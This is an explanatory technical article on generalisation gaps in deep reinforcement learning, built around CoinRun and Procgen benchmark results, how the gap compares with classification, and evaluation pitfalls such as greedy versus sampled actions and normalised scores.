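# Generalisation gaps in reinforcement learning, and why bounds made for classifiers fail to predict them

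## Levels, returns and the generalisation gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward. The agent acts in an environment, which returns a new situation and sometimes a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. For a long time researchers mostly tested agents in the same environments they had used for training. When they began to use separate environments for testing, they found that agents with near-perfect scores on familiar levels of a game often played new levels of the same game much worse. The size of that drop is the generalisation gap. Classification, the task of labelling things such as photographs, has a gap of the same kind, and a large body of theory bounds it. Whether those bounds carry over to reinforcement learning depends on how closely the two settings match.

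### One level of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure the gap. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles stand between them, some of them moving, and touching one kills the character.

At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, and responds with an action such as running or jumping. The game then advances by one step and gives a reward, which is a fixed positive amount if the character has just reached the coin and zero otherwise. An episode is one run of the game, which ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 steps.

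The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In nearly all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network. The return is the total reward from one episode, and during training later rewards usually count for less. If r_t is the reward at step t, the discounted return is r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999. A good CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so a coin reached after 50 steps keeps about 95 per cent of its value and one reached after 500 steps keeps about 61 per cent. Researchers commonly set γ to 1 when they score a trained agent, so the average CoinRun return is the value of the coin multiplied by the share of episodes in which the agent reached it.

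A program called the generator builds each level from a number called a seed. CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds, a little over four billion. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun in which the coin is worth 10. In Procgen the generator also picks the artwork and backgrounds, so two levels can differ in ways that don't affect how to play them.

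### From average returns to the gap

A generator and a random choice of seed define a distribution over levels. To measure generalisation, an experimenter draws n levels from it and trains the agent only on those, usually with many plays of each. For Procgen's easy setting, experimenters usually train on 200 levels for 25 million time steps.

Write R(π, ℓ) for the return that policy π can expect on level ℓ. (It is an expectation because the policy may pick its actions at random.) The average return on the training levels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ is

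J_train(π) = [R(π, ℓ₁) + … + R(π, ℓₙ)] / n,

and the expected return over the whole distribution is

J(π) = E[R(π, ℓ)], with ℓ drawn afresh from the generator.

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define the generalisation gap as J_train(π) − J(π), a direct translation from classification. Experimenters cannot test a policy on all four billion levels, so they estimate J on held-out levels, which come from the same generator but were not used in training.

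Both sets of levels come from one source, so a policy fixed before any levels were drawn would have no gap on average, and J_train would be an unbiased estimate of J. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard inequality for such a policy: with probability at least 1 − δ, the average return over n independent episodes lies within c√(ln(2/δ)/2n) of its expectation, where c is the width of the range of possible returns. With a coin worth 10 (c = 10) and one episode on each of 200 levels, that distance is about 0.96 at 95 per cent confidence. The inequality does not cover the trained policy on its training levels, because the algorithm picked that policy for doing well on them. Levels are held out so that the inequality applies when the trained policy is tested.

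The gap is a difference, and it leaves out how well the agent plays. Take two imaginary CoinRun agents and set them beside a policy that picks every action uniformly at random:

| Policy | Average return, training levels | Average return, held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9.8 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Agent B | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Random actions | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

Agent A reaches the coin on 78 per cent of new levels. Agent B has the same gap but does no better than chance on new levels. The figure for random play is realistic. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured 3.28 for a uniformly random policy on held-out levels of Procgen's CoinRun. The random policy has the best gap in the table and is useless. A milder form of this occurs in real results. In some Procgen games, the gap is small only because the agents play both training and new levels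 badly. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test return.

### The comparison with classification

In classification, the data are pairs (x, y), such as a photograph and its correct label, drawn from a fixed distribution. A predictor f guesses a label for each x, and a loss function scores the guess, in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The training error is the average loss on the n examples the algorithm learned from. The true error is the expected loss over the distribution, and the test error estimates it on examples kept aside. The gap is test error minus training error, so a classifier that mislabels 2 per cent of its training photographs and 10 per cent of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points. For returns, the gap is training minus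 test, because a low loss is good and a low return is bad. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write out both versions, with training and test seeds in place of training and test examples.

The formulas for classification and reinforcement learning look alike, but Wang and colleagues point to two differences. In classification, changing the predictor changes the loss on each sample but not the distribution of samples, whereas in reinforcement learning, changing the policy changes the distribution of episodes but not the reward function.

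A classifier receives the same photographs whatever it predicts, but a policy's actions affect what it observes next. In CoinRun, a policy that runs into the first saw observes only the opening of the level, while one that jumps over the saw observes what comes after it and may then fail in places the weaker policy never reached. A small change to the network can alter one action early in an episode and, as a result, every later observation. For the same reason, the usual training methods cannot work from a fixed dataset and have to keep collecting new episodes with the policy as it improves.

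The parallel partly holds if each whole level is treated as one example. The 200 training levels stay fixed while the policy changes, and the return R(π, ℓ) takes the place of the loss. But a classifier's loss on an example depends on a single output of the network, whereas a return in CoinRun can depend on up to 1,000 consecutive outputs, each of which helps determine the next input. The n in J_train is also only 200, the number of independent draws from the level generator, even though an agent that trains for 25 million steps on those levels sees millions of images.

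### New levels and changed environments

A held-out level is new to the agent but comes from the generator that produced the training levels. Irpan and Song call the loss of performance on such levels out-of-sample error. They call the loss out-of-distribution error when the environment changes in ways that the generator would never produce. The gap J_train − J includes only out-of-sample error.

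In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then changed the environment by placing the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Ordinary held-out levels could not have exposed this, however many were used, because "run to the end" and "get the coin" earn the same return when the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned the wrong goal can therefore have a generalisation gap of zero on those levels.

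The coin's position is only one of many things that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possibilities into five sources:

- the distribution of starting states, which covers the moved coin;
- the way a state turns into an observation, for instance new colours or a new camera angle;
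- the way the agent's policy turns into actions in practice, as distinct from what training optimises;
- the dynamics, such as stronger gravity;
- the reward.

No method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, so a good result under one kind of change is weak evidence of how a method will do under the others.

Papers do not always classify these gaps in the same way. Wang and colleagues divide the difference between training and test into an intrinsic and an external part, and they count CoinRun's gap as mostly external because the training and test levels differ. Under the definitions used here, it is an ordinary gap because both sets of levels come from one generator. The choice of definition matters when a theorem covers only one of the two parts.

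### One policy for every level

In classification, each example's correct label does not depend on the other examples, so a single predictor could in principle label them all correctly. In reinforcement learning, there may be no single policy that is optimal on every level. Irpan and Song therefore propose that benchmarks should satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality, which requires that one policy be optimal on all training and test levels.

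Their example of a benchmark that breaks the rule is a simulated robot whose gravity varies from level to level. The robot observes the positions and speeds of its joints, but a single observation does not reveal the strength of gravity. The best movement depends on gravity, so a policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot be optimal in both weak and strong gravity.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the problem to a minimal example. Each level has a hidden bit c, and the agent chooses an action a, which is also 0 or 1. It earns a reward of 1 if a differs from c and 0 if they are equal. Suppose c is 0 on half of all levels and 1 on the other half. An agent that cannot see c then earns 1/2 on average over the distribution, whatever it does.

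Suppose that each level also has its own background picture, unrelated to c. An agent can memorise the right action for each training background and earn 1 on the training levels, but it still earns 1/2 on new levels, so the gap is 1/2. More training levels do not help as long as the agent can memorise them all, and no algorithm can raise the held-out return, because the observation does not contain the information it would need. The only way to shrink the gap is to do worse on the training levels. An agent that ignores the backgrounds and always chooses 0 will have a gap near zero once there are many training levels, but it does no better on new ones. If the agent could see c, a policy could earn 1 on every level, and the same gap of 1/2 would reflect a failure of learning rather than missing information.

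The fix is to give the policy the information it needs to identify the best action. Irpan and Song mention adding the hidden parameter to the observation, or letting the policy remember past observations and actions so that it can infer the parameter. The original CoinRun needed a similar fix. The right moment to jump depends on the character's speed, which a single frame does not show, so the designers painted two small squares in the corner of each observation to encode it.

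Not every application needs the principle. Someone who wants one robust controller for many robots may be content with the policy that has the best average return, even if it is optimal for none of them. Irpan and Song accept this as a practical aim. They object on grounds of measurement and theory, because without the principle the policy that is best on the training levels may not be the one wanted for the whole distribution, and the benchmark starts to resemble a test of memorisation.

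Procgen's games seem to come close to meeting the condition. A different background does not change when to jump. Cobbe and colleagues also found that policies without memory do about as well as policies with it in the standard Procgen games, which suggests that earlier frames would add little to the current one. A large gap in these games is therefore more likely to come from what the agent learned than from what it could not see.

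## Test performance as the number of training levels grows

A generator can supply any number of levels, so experimenters can easily vary the size of the training set while keeping everything else fixed. The experiments that established the gap did this and showed that agents need thousands of levels, and in some games tens of thousands, before they play new levels as well as familiar ones.

### The CoinRun curve

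Cobbe and colleagues trained nine CoinRun agents, eight on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unbounded set, with a fresh random seed for every episode. All nine trained for 256 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. Each final score is an average over 10,000 episodes, with no further learning on the test levels. The researchers ran the experiment five times with newly drawn training sets, first with a small three-layer network and then with a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN.

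Every agent trained for the same number of steps, so those with few levels replayed them far more often. The agent with an unbounded set of levels saw about 2 million different ones. An agent that played as many episodes on only 100 levels would have seen each one about 20,000 times.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the coin.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
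|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With the small network, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and still noticed some at 16,000, where the gap was 1.7 percentage points. The unbounded agent in the last row almost never sees a level twice, so it should have practically no gap, yet its two scores differ by 0.8 points. The 1.7-point gap is therefore not far above the noise, unlike the 33-point gap at 100 levels.

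The two networks closed the gap in different ways. Between 100 and 8,000 levels, the small network's gap shrank by about 28 points, but more than 10 of those came from worse play on the training levels. IMPALA-CNN's gap shrank by 32 points, nearly all of it from better play on new levels. (Network design and regularisation also change the gap at a fixed number of levels, as a later section describes.)

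The gap also did not shrink at the 1/√n rate that the inequality for a fixed policy might suggest. At that rate, going from 100 to 500 levels would divide the gap by 2.2, but the small network's gap fell only from 32.7 to 27.3 points, a factor of 1.2. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 levels would halve it, but the measured gap fell by a factor of seven.

### Training scores that rise with more levels

A classifier's training accuracy usually falls as examples are added, because a larger training set is harder to fit. The small CoinRun network's training performance also fell as the number of levels grew to 8,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant, training performance rose with the number of levels.

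Levels in CoinRun-Platforms are larger, with several coins scattered over platforms and monsters moving between them. Each coin is worth 1, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so Cobbe and colleagues gave the network an LSTM, a component that carries information from one time step to the next. They trained each agent for 2 billion steps and ran the experiment three times.

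| Training levels | Return, training levels | Return, test levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unbounded | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Training return fell as the number of training levels grew to 1,600, then rose. The agent trained on an unbounded set of levels earned a higher return on levels it had never seen than the agent trained on 100 levels earned on those same 100 after 2 billion steps of training.

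Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels differ widely in difficulty, and an agent trained on more of them is more likely to learn skills that transfer between training levels. This matters less in classification, where every training example comes with its correct label. An agent has to find a reward before it can learn from it, and on a hard level it may never find one. Skills learned on easier levels can help it do so.

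Two other experiments make this explanation plausible. In each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO only on a single hard level, and after 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) tested an explicit curriculum in Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, using a level generator with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. An agent trained only at difficulty 1 won none of its test games at that difficulty. An agent that started at difficulty 0, with levels made slightly harder after each win and slightly easier after each loss, won 57 per cent. The same schedule did badly in a second game, Boulderdash, where the agent never got past a difficulty of about 0.2.

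Neither experiment shows that a curriculum caused the rise in CoinRun-Platforms. The CoinRun-Platforms agents had also not finished learning. With unlimited levels, training levelled off only after about 6 billion steps, at a return of about 20, so part of the curve may reflect how quickly agents learn rather than how well they can eventually play.

The third game, RandomMazes, needed the most levels relative to its simplicity. Each level is a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch around it. After 256 million steps, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of those and 68 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 mazes the figures were 99 and 87 per cent. The gap fell to about 1 point at 64,000 mazes and disappeared at 128,000. Training scores rose here too, from 92 per cent at 1,000 mazes to 98 per cent at 8,000. The number of levels needed can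 differ greatly between games. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN without a memory needed only 4,000 levels to bring its gap below 2 points.

### From generated to human-designed levels

Training on more levels from a generator prepares an agent for other levels from that generator, but whether the agent can play levels from elsewhere depends on what the generator produces. Justesen and colleagues studied this in four arcade games, each with five human-designed levels. They wrote a generator for each game, with between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ possible levels depending on the difficulty, and trained agents on a new level in each episode. They then tested the agents on both generated and human-designed levels.

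The table shows scores for the better of the two training methods in each game (fixed difficulty for Solarfox and Boulderdash, rising difficulty for Zelda and Frogs). Each score is a percentage of the maximum possible on that set of levels.

| Game | Generated levels, difficulty 1 | Human-designed levels, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63 | 45 to 76 |
| Zelda | 66 | 11 to 47 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 10 to 20 |
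| Frogs | 57 | 0 on all five |

The Solarfox agent played human-designed levels about as well as generated ones, although that result comes from a single training run. The Frogs agent won more than half of its generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. A shortage of training levels cannot explain the difference, because both generators could produce an almost unlimited number.

Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game and plotted them with the human-designed levels on a two-dimensional map to see how similar they were. The human-designed levels fell inside clusters of generated levels in Solarfox, but all five in Boulderdash lay far outside. One human-designed Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four lay near a cluster of generated levels, but the agents still lost on all of them, so position on the map does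 not fully explain the failures. Zelda's human-designed levels did not stand out on the map either, yet scores on them were much lower than on generated levels.

There were too few human-designed levels for agents trained only on them to generalise well. A Zelda agent trained on one of these levels scored 6.97 out of 8 on it, but on three of the other four it did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

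### Procgen and the standard training sets

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all sixteen Procgen games. They trained PPO agents in hard mode on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps with four runs per setting. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In many games, training return rose once the set had passed a certain size, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

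The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as was common in older video-game benchmarks. An agent moved on to the next level only after completing the current one, and it rarely got beyond the twentieth. In most games it became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the order shuffled showed that it had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

Measuring a full curve for every new method would take too much computing time. One hard-mode run of 200 million steps takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so running each of the sixteen games once takes 384 hours for a single training-set size. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended one size, 500 levels, because it lies near the point where generalisation begins to take effect. For researchers with less computing power, they offered an easy mode with 200 levels and 25 million steps, where a run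 takes about three hours. Both training sets are far smaller than the 10,000 levels that some games need, a deliberate choice to test agents where a gap is likely.

Researchers still use both protocols, with variations. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept the 500 hard levels but covered only eight games and stopped training at 50 million steps. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 levels in hard mode, which makes those scores difficult to compare with scores from training on 500.

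To combine games with different scoring, Procgen uses a normalised return,

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_max is the highest practical score and R_min is the score of a policy trained with its observations blanked out. In easy CoinRun these are 10 and 5. R_min can differ from the return of a policy that acts at random, because training can teach even a blindfolded policy which actions tend to pay.

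### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports both training and test scores for every game under the 200-level protocol, which show how much of the gap remains. Its agent, HYPER++, represents its observations in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of possible futures grows with each move in a game. The agent also includes several changes that keep training stable. It did best when trained with phasic policy gradient (PPG), a successor to PPO that alternates between improving the policy and improving the network's estimates of future reward.

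The table compares this agent with their ordinary PPO agent. Each pair of numbers gives the return on training levels, then the return on test levels, averaged over six runs. The gap columns show the difference divided by R_max − R_min to make the games comparable, so a gap of 1 would equal the full range.

| Game | PPO, training → test | PPO gap | HYPER++ with PPG, training → test | HYPER++ gap |
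|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8.88 → 6.43 | 0.49 | 9.08 → 6.03 | 0.61 |
| Jumper | 8.17 → 5.08 | 0.44 | 8.62 → 5.22 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 6.78 → 3.68 | 0.48 | 5.37 → 3.55 | 0.28 |
| Ninja | 5.65 → 4.65 | 0.15 | 9.13 → 7.45 | 0.26 |
| CoinRun | 7.37 → 6.13 | 0.25 | 9.80 → 9.02 | 0.16 |
| BigFish | 7.81 → 3.60 | 0.11 | 27.42 → 23.15 | 0.11 |
| Climber | 7.79 → 5.89 | 0.18 | 8.02 → 6.88 | 0.11 |
| Dodgeball | 3.28 → 1.79 | 0.09 | 13.17 → 11.63 | 0.09 |
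| CaveFlyer | 6.41 → 5.22 | 0.14 | 6.03 → 5.43 | 0.07 |
| Leaper | 3.35 → 3.58 | −0.03 | 6.82 → 6.33 | 0.07 |
| FruitBot | 29.40 → 27.88 | 0.04 | 31.63 → 29.72 | 0.06 |
| Chaser | 5.04 → 4.55 | 0.04 | 8.86 → 8.31 | 0.04 |
| Plunder | 5.30 → 4.71 | 0.02 | 13.67 → 12.58 | 0.04 |
| BossFight | 9.40 → 9.50 | −0.01 | 11.31 → 10.89 | 0.03 |
| StarPilot | 31.14 → 30.44 | 0.01 | 45.33 → 43.70 | 0.03 |
| Miner | 8.52 → 7.15 | 0.12 | 6.77 → 6.62 | 0.01 |

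HYPER++ with PPG, the newer agent, plays new levels much better than PPO, with a normalised test score of 0.52 against 0.26. These are interquartile means (the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores). But its training score is higher by nearly as much, at 0.69 against 0.45. Averaged over the sixteen games, the gap between training and test scores is 0.15 for HYPER++ with PPG and 0.16 for PPO, so most of the improvement came from playing better on both familiar and new levels.

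The remaining gap is concentrated in a few games. In Maze, the agent does well on its 200 training levels but only a little better than a blindfolded policy on new ones. In Heist, it only matches the blindfolded policy on new levels. Both games are set in mazes, and Jumper's generator starts from a maze-like layout, so the agent may struggle to find a route through an unfamiliar maze. RandomMazes required a very large number of levels, which fits this explanation. Chaser also has mazes but almost no gap. However, its generator removes the dead ends, and its rewards are spread throughout the maze.

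In games such as StarPilot and BossFight, the differences between training and test scores are smaller than the variation between runs. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PPO's training and test performance on 200 easy levels as significantly different in all sixteen games. Klein and colleagues' PPO scores do not support this, since test scores are slightly higher than training scores in two of the games.

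Changing the network can narrow the gap. Trumpp and colleagues added a step to IMPALA-CNN that averages each of its final feature maps into a single number, which makes the network less sensitive to where things are on the screen. In easy mode, the new network scored slightly higher than the original on training levels and outscored it by more on new ones. Their largest version scored 17 per cent higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN they tested, with 35 per cent fewer parameters.

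*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of algorithm, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. On new levels the algorithm scored 54.9 in StarPilot and 16.0 in Dodgeball, well above HYPER++ in both. In Maze it scored only 2.0, less than half the score of a policy that cannot see the game, although this may partly reflect how the agent chose its actions during testing. Chen and colleagues report a normalised mean of 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO. Applying Procgen's constants to their game-by-game scores gives 0.34, and the mean reaches 0.40 only if the negative values for Maze and Heist count as zero. They give no table of training scores, so the size of the gap between training and test performance is unknown.

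Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the protocol is the same. Chen and colleagues' PPO baseline scored 8.8 on new CoinRun levels, while Klein and colleagues' PPO agent scored 6.1. The 2.7-point difference is more than twice the gap Klein and colleagues measured between PPO's training and test scores in CoinRun.

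## What a reported gap does and does not show

Scores can differ by that much even between two tests of the same trained network. To score a policy, a researcher has to choose which version of the network to test, how it picks its actions, which levels it plays, how to rescale the returns and how many training runs to average. Keshari measured the effect of several of these choices in Procgen and compared every score with a random floor, which is the return of a policy that picks uniformly among the 15 actions, on the same levels and under the same test procedure.

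Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels in each of eight games for 8 million steps. Half the agents used IMPALA-CNN and half used a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each architecture was trained three times per game, for a total of 48 networks. Further runs in StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist lasted 25 million steps. Each final network played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels.

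After 8 million steps, the average gap was almost the same in Miner (1.55) and Heist (1.54), but only the Miner agents had learned something that demonstrably worked on new levels. They scored 5.93 on those levels, about five times the random floor of 1.17. The Heist agents scored 2.88, slightly below their floor of 3.15.

### Sampled and greedy actions in Miner

A PPO network outputs a probability for each action. At test time the program can either sample an action at random from those probabilities, as it does in training, or act greedily by always taking the most probable action. The choice hardly matters if the network puts nearly all the probability on one action, but otherwise the two rules are different policies.

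In Miner, a robot digs through dirt to collect diamonds and then has to reach an exit without being crushed by a falling boulder. Sampling actions from the policy scored 5.93 on the test levels, and all six runs beat the chance-level floor. With the same weights on the same levels, greedy play scored 0.60, and all six runs fell below the floor. On training levels, sampling scored 7.48 and greedy play scored 1.21, against a floor of 1.24. Greedy play therefore has the smaller gap, 0.61 against 1.55, even though it does no better than chance on either set.

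The table shows average returns on held-out levels after 8 million steps.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

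Greedy play did better in all six FruitBot runs and five of the six BossFight runs, but no single correction converts one column into the other.

Greedy play can be worse than random because it can get stuck. Procgen's games are deterministic, so if an action leaves the picture unchanged, a greedy policy without memory may repeat it until the episode ends. Random play would eventually do something else. (A later section explains why random actions can help on new levels.)

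Duplicate actions are another possible cause. Suppose three buttons all move the robot left and the network gives each a probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.4 on a button that moves it up. Moving left has a total probability of 0.6, but the greedy rule selects the up button because it has the highest individual probability. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the type of action on 38 per cent of steps in Miner and 73 per cent in Heist, but the scores did not improve. Getting stuck is therefore the more likely cause, although the test was rough because it grouped actions by their effects during random play, and those effects may differ in situations that a trained agent reaches.

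Published work seldom makes clear whether agents' actions were sampled or chosen greedily during testing. Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents (those that, like PPO, adjust action probabilities directly). Nine of them did not set the rule explicitly where the test code picks an action, so sampling came from a default or from the training code. None of the projects measured training and test returns by different procedures, and the audit is not evidence that any published score is wrong. For an agent that learns the value of each action, greedy testing is the natural choice because the greedy policy is the trained policy.

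### Longer training in Heist

In Heist the agent has to find coloured keys in a maze, open the matching locks and take a gem. The only reward is 10 for taking the gem, so random play's return of 3.15 means that it completes about 32 per cent of levels.

| Policy | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 8 million steps, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
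| 25 million steps, sampled | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| 8 million steps, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 25 million steps, greedy | 3.55 | 0.92 | 2.62 |

With sampling, the longer runs completed 69 per cent of their training levels, up from 44 per cent, but still only 30 per cent of new ones. The gap more than doubled, although the agents played new levels no worse than before. It grew because the agents learned more about their 200 training levels, and this extra learning did not measurably help them on new ones.

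The random policy has a gap of 0.39, although it cannot have memorised anything. Each of its two scores has a standard error of 0.24, so the difference between them is within the noise. Subtracting 0.39 from the trained agents' gap of 3.94 leaves 3.55. This correction makes little difference here, but it could matter for a gap of half a point.

These results do not prove that the Heist agents are exactly as good as chance. After the longer runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their held-out return minus the floor is −0.73 to 0.44, so they might complete anywhere from about 7 percentage points fewer levels than random play to about 4 more. The longer runs differed from the shorter ones in more than training length. They used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, and so made 381 large policy updates instead of 1,953 small ones.

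A smaller gap can misleadingly suggest that a network generalises better. In the longer Heist runs, IMPALA-CNN's gap was 1.06 larger than the variant's, a statistically significant difference, but 36 per cent of that difference came from the variant's lower scores on the training levels. On new levels, IMPALA-CNN scored about 2.7 and the variant about 3.3, both close to the floor of 3.15.

Keshari's agents were weak. Their mean normalised score on new levels was 0.19 after 8 million steps, partly because the training code did not rescale rewards as Procgen's usual PPO code does. The study covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, mostly with three runs per network. The Miner result comes from policies that still spread their probabilities widely, so it may not apply to fully trained agents. In StarPilot, where the policies concentrated their probabilities most, the two rules gave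 the same score within the noise. The Heist result seems more general, since the stronger PPO and HYPER++ agents described earlier also scored only about 3.6 on new levels.

### Entropy and equivalent actions

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probabilities. For action probabilities p₁, …, p₁₅ it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₅ ln p₁₅),

which is 0 when one action is certain and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 when all are equally likely. It is tempting to read high entropy as a sign that the agent has not finished learning. Keshari tried this with a threshold of 2.0, and six of the eight games exceeded it. In four of those six (FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), the sampled policy was clearly above the random floor on new levels.

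Much of the entropy came from duplicate actions. Procgen offers the same 15 actions in every game, even where some do nothing or repeat others. A policy that always moves left still has an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if it chooses evenly among three actions that all move left.

Keshari found the duplicate actions by copying 400 situations from each game, trying every action in each, and comparing the pictures and rewards over the next five steps. FruitBot had 4 distinct kinds of action and StarPilot had 11. Depending on the game, 32 to 66 per cent of the entropy came from choosing among actions with identical effects. In Miner, merging these actions cut the entropy from 2.08 to 0.72. High entropy is therefore a reason to check whether sampled and greedy scores differ, but it cannot show whether an agent has learned to play.

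### Checkpoints and level draws

In six of the eleven projects that tested on held-out levels, the test score was a running average over recent episodes, collected while training continued, rather than the score of a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one moment in training). The average therefore mixes results from several versions of the policy. The training score was computed the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the gap does not describe any single policy.

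The score of the best checkpoint tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with very short training. The published scores of the CURL algorithm were the best of ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, it far surpassed CURL's published results. DER also appeared to be better than CURL under the standard procedure. In a generalisation study, choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score would make the gap look too small, because the held-out levels would have helped to select the policy.

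The choice of levels also adds noise. Unless the researcher fixes a seed, Procgen picks a different selection from the test set each time. Keshari tested every network on three fixed selections. In the longer Heist runs, the p-value for the difference between the two networks on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the selection. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the networks were equally good, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off. A researcher with only one selection could therefore have reported either a significant difference or none. All three selections came from the same 100 levels, so they don't show how much a different set of 100 levels would change the result.

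### Normalised returns

Subtracting one normalised return from another cancels R_min, the blindfolded policy's score, so a normalised gap does not show how close either score is to chance. To judge that, the reader needs both scores and a reference point.

The reference point also matters, because the R_min that Cobbe and colleagues chose, a blindfolded policy's score, is usually higher than the random floor. Keshari's Dodgeball agents scored 1.09 on new levels, above the random floor of 0.47 but below the R_min of 1.5. They therefore beat chance but did not show that they could use what was on the screen. R_min is the stricter test of skill, though the random floor has the advantage of being measured on the same levels as the agents' scores.

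Some papers instead divide each score by PPO's score in the same game. Agarwal and colleagues advise against averaging these ratios because a few games can dominate the result. For example, the HYPER++ agent from the previous section scored on average 2.0 times as much as PPO on new levels, but the average falls to 1.4 without BigFish and Dodgeball.

### Training runs and statistical tests

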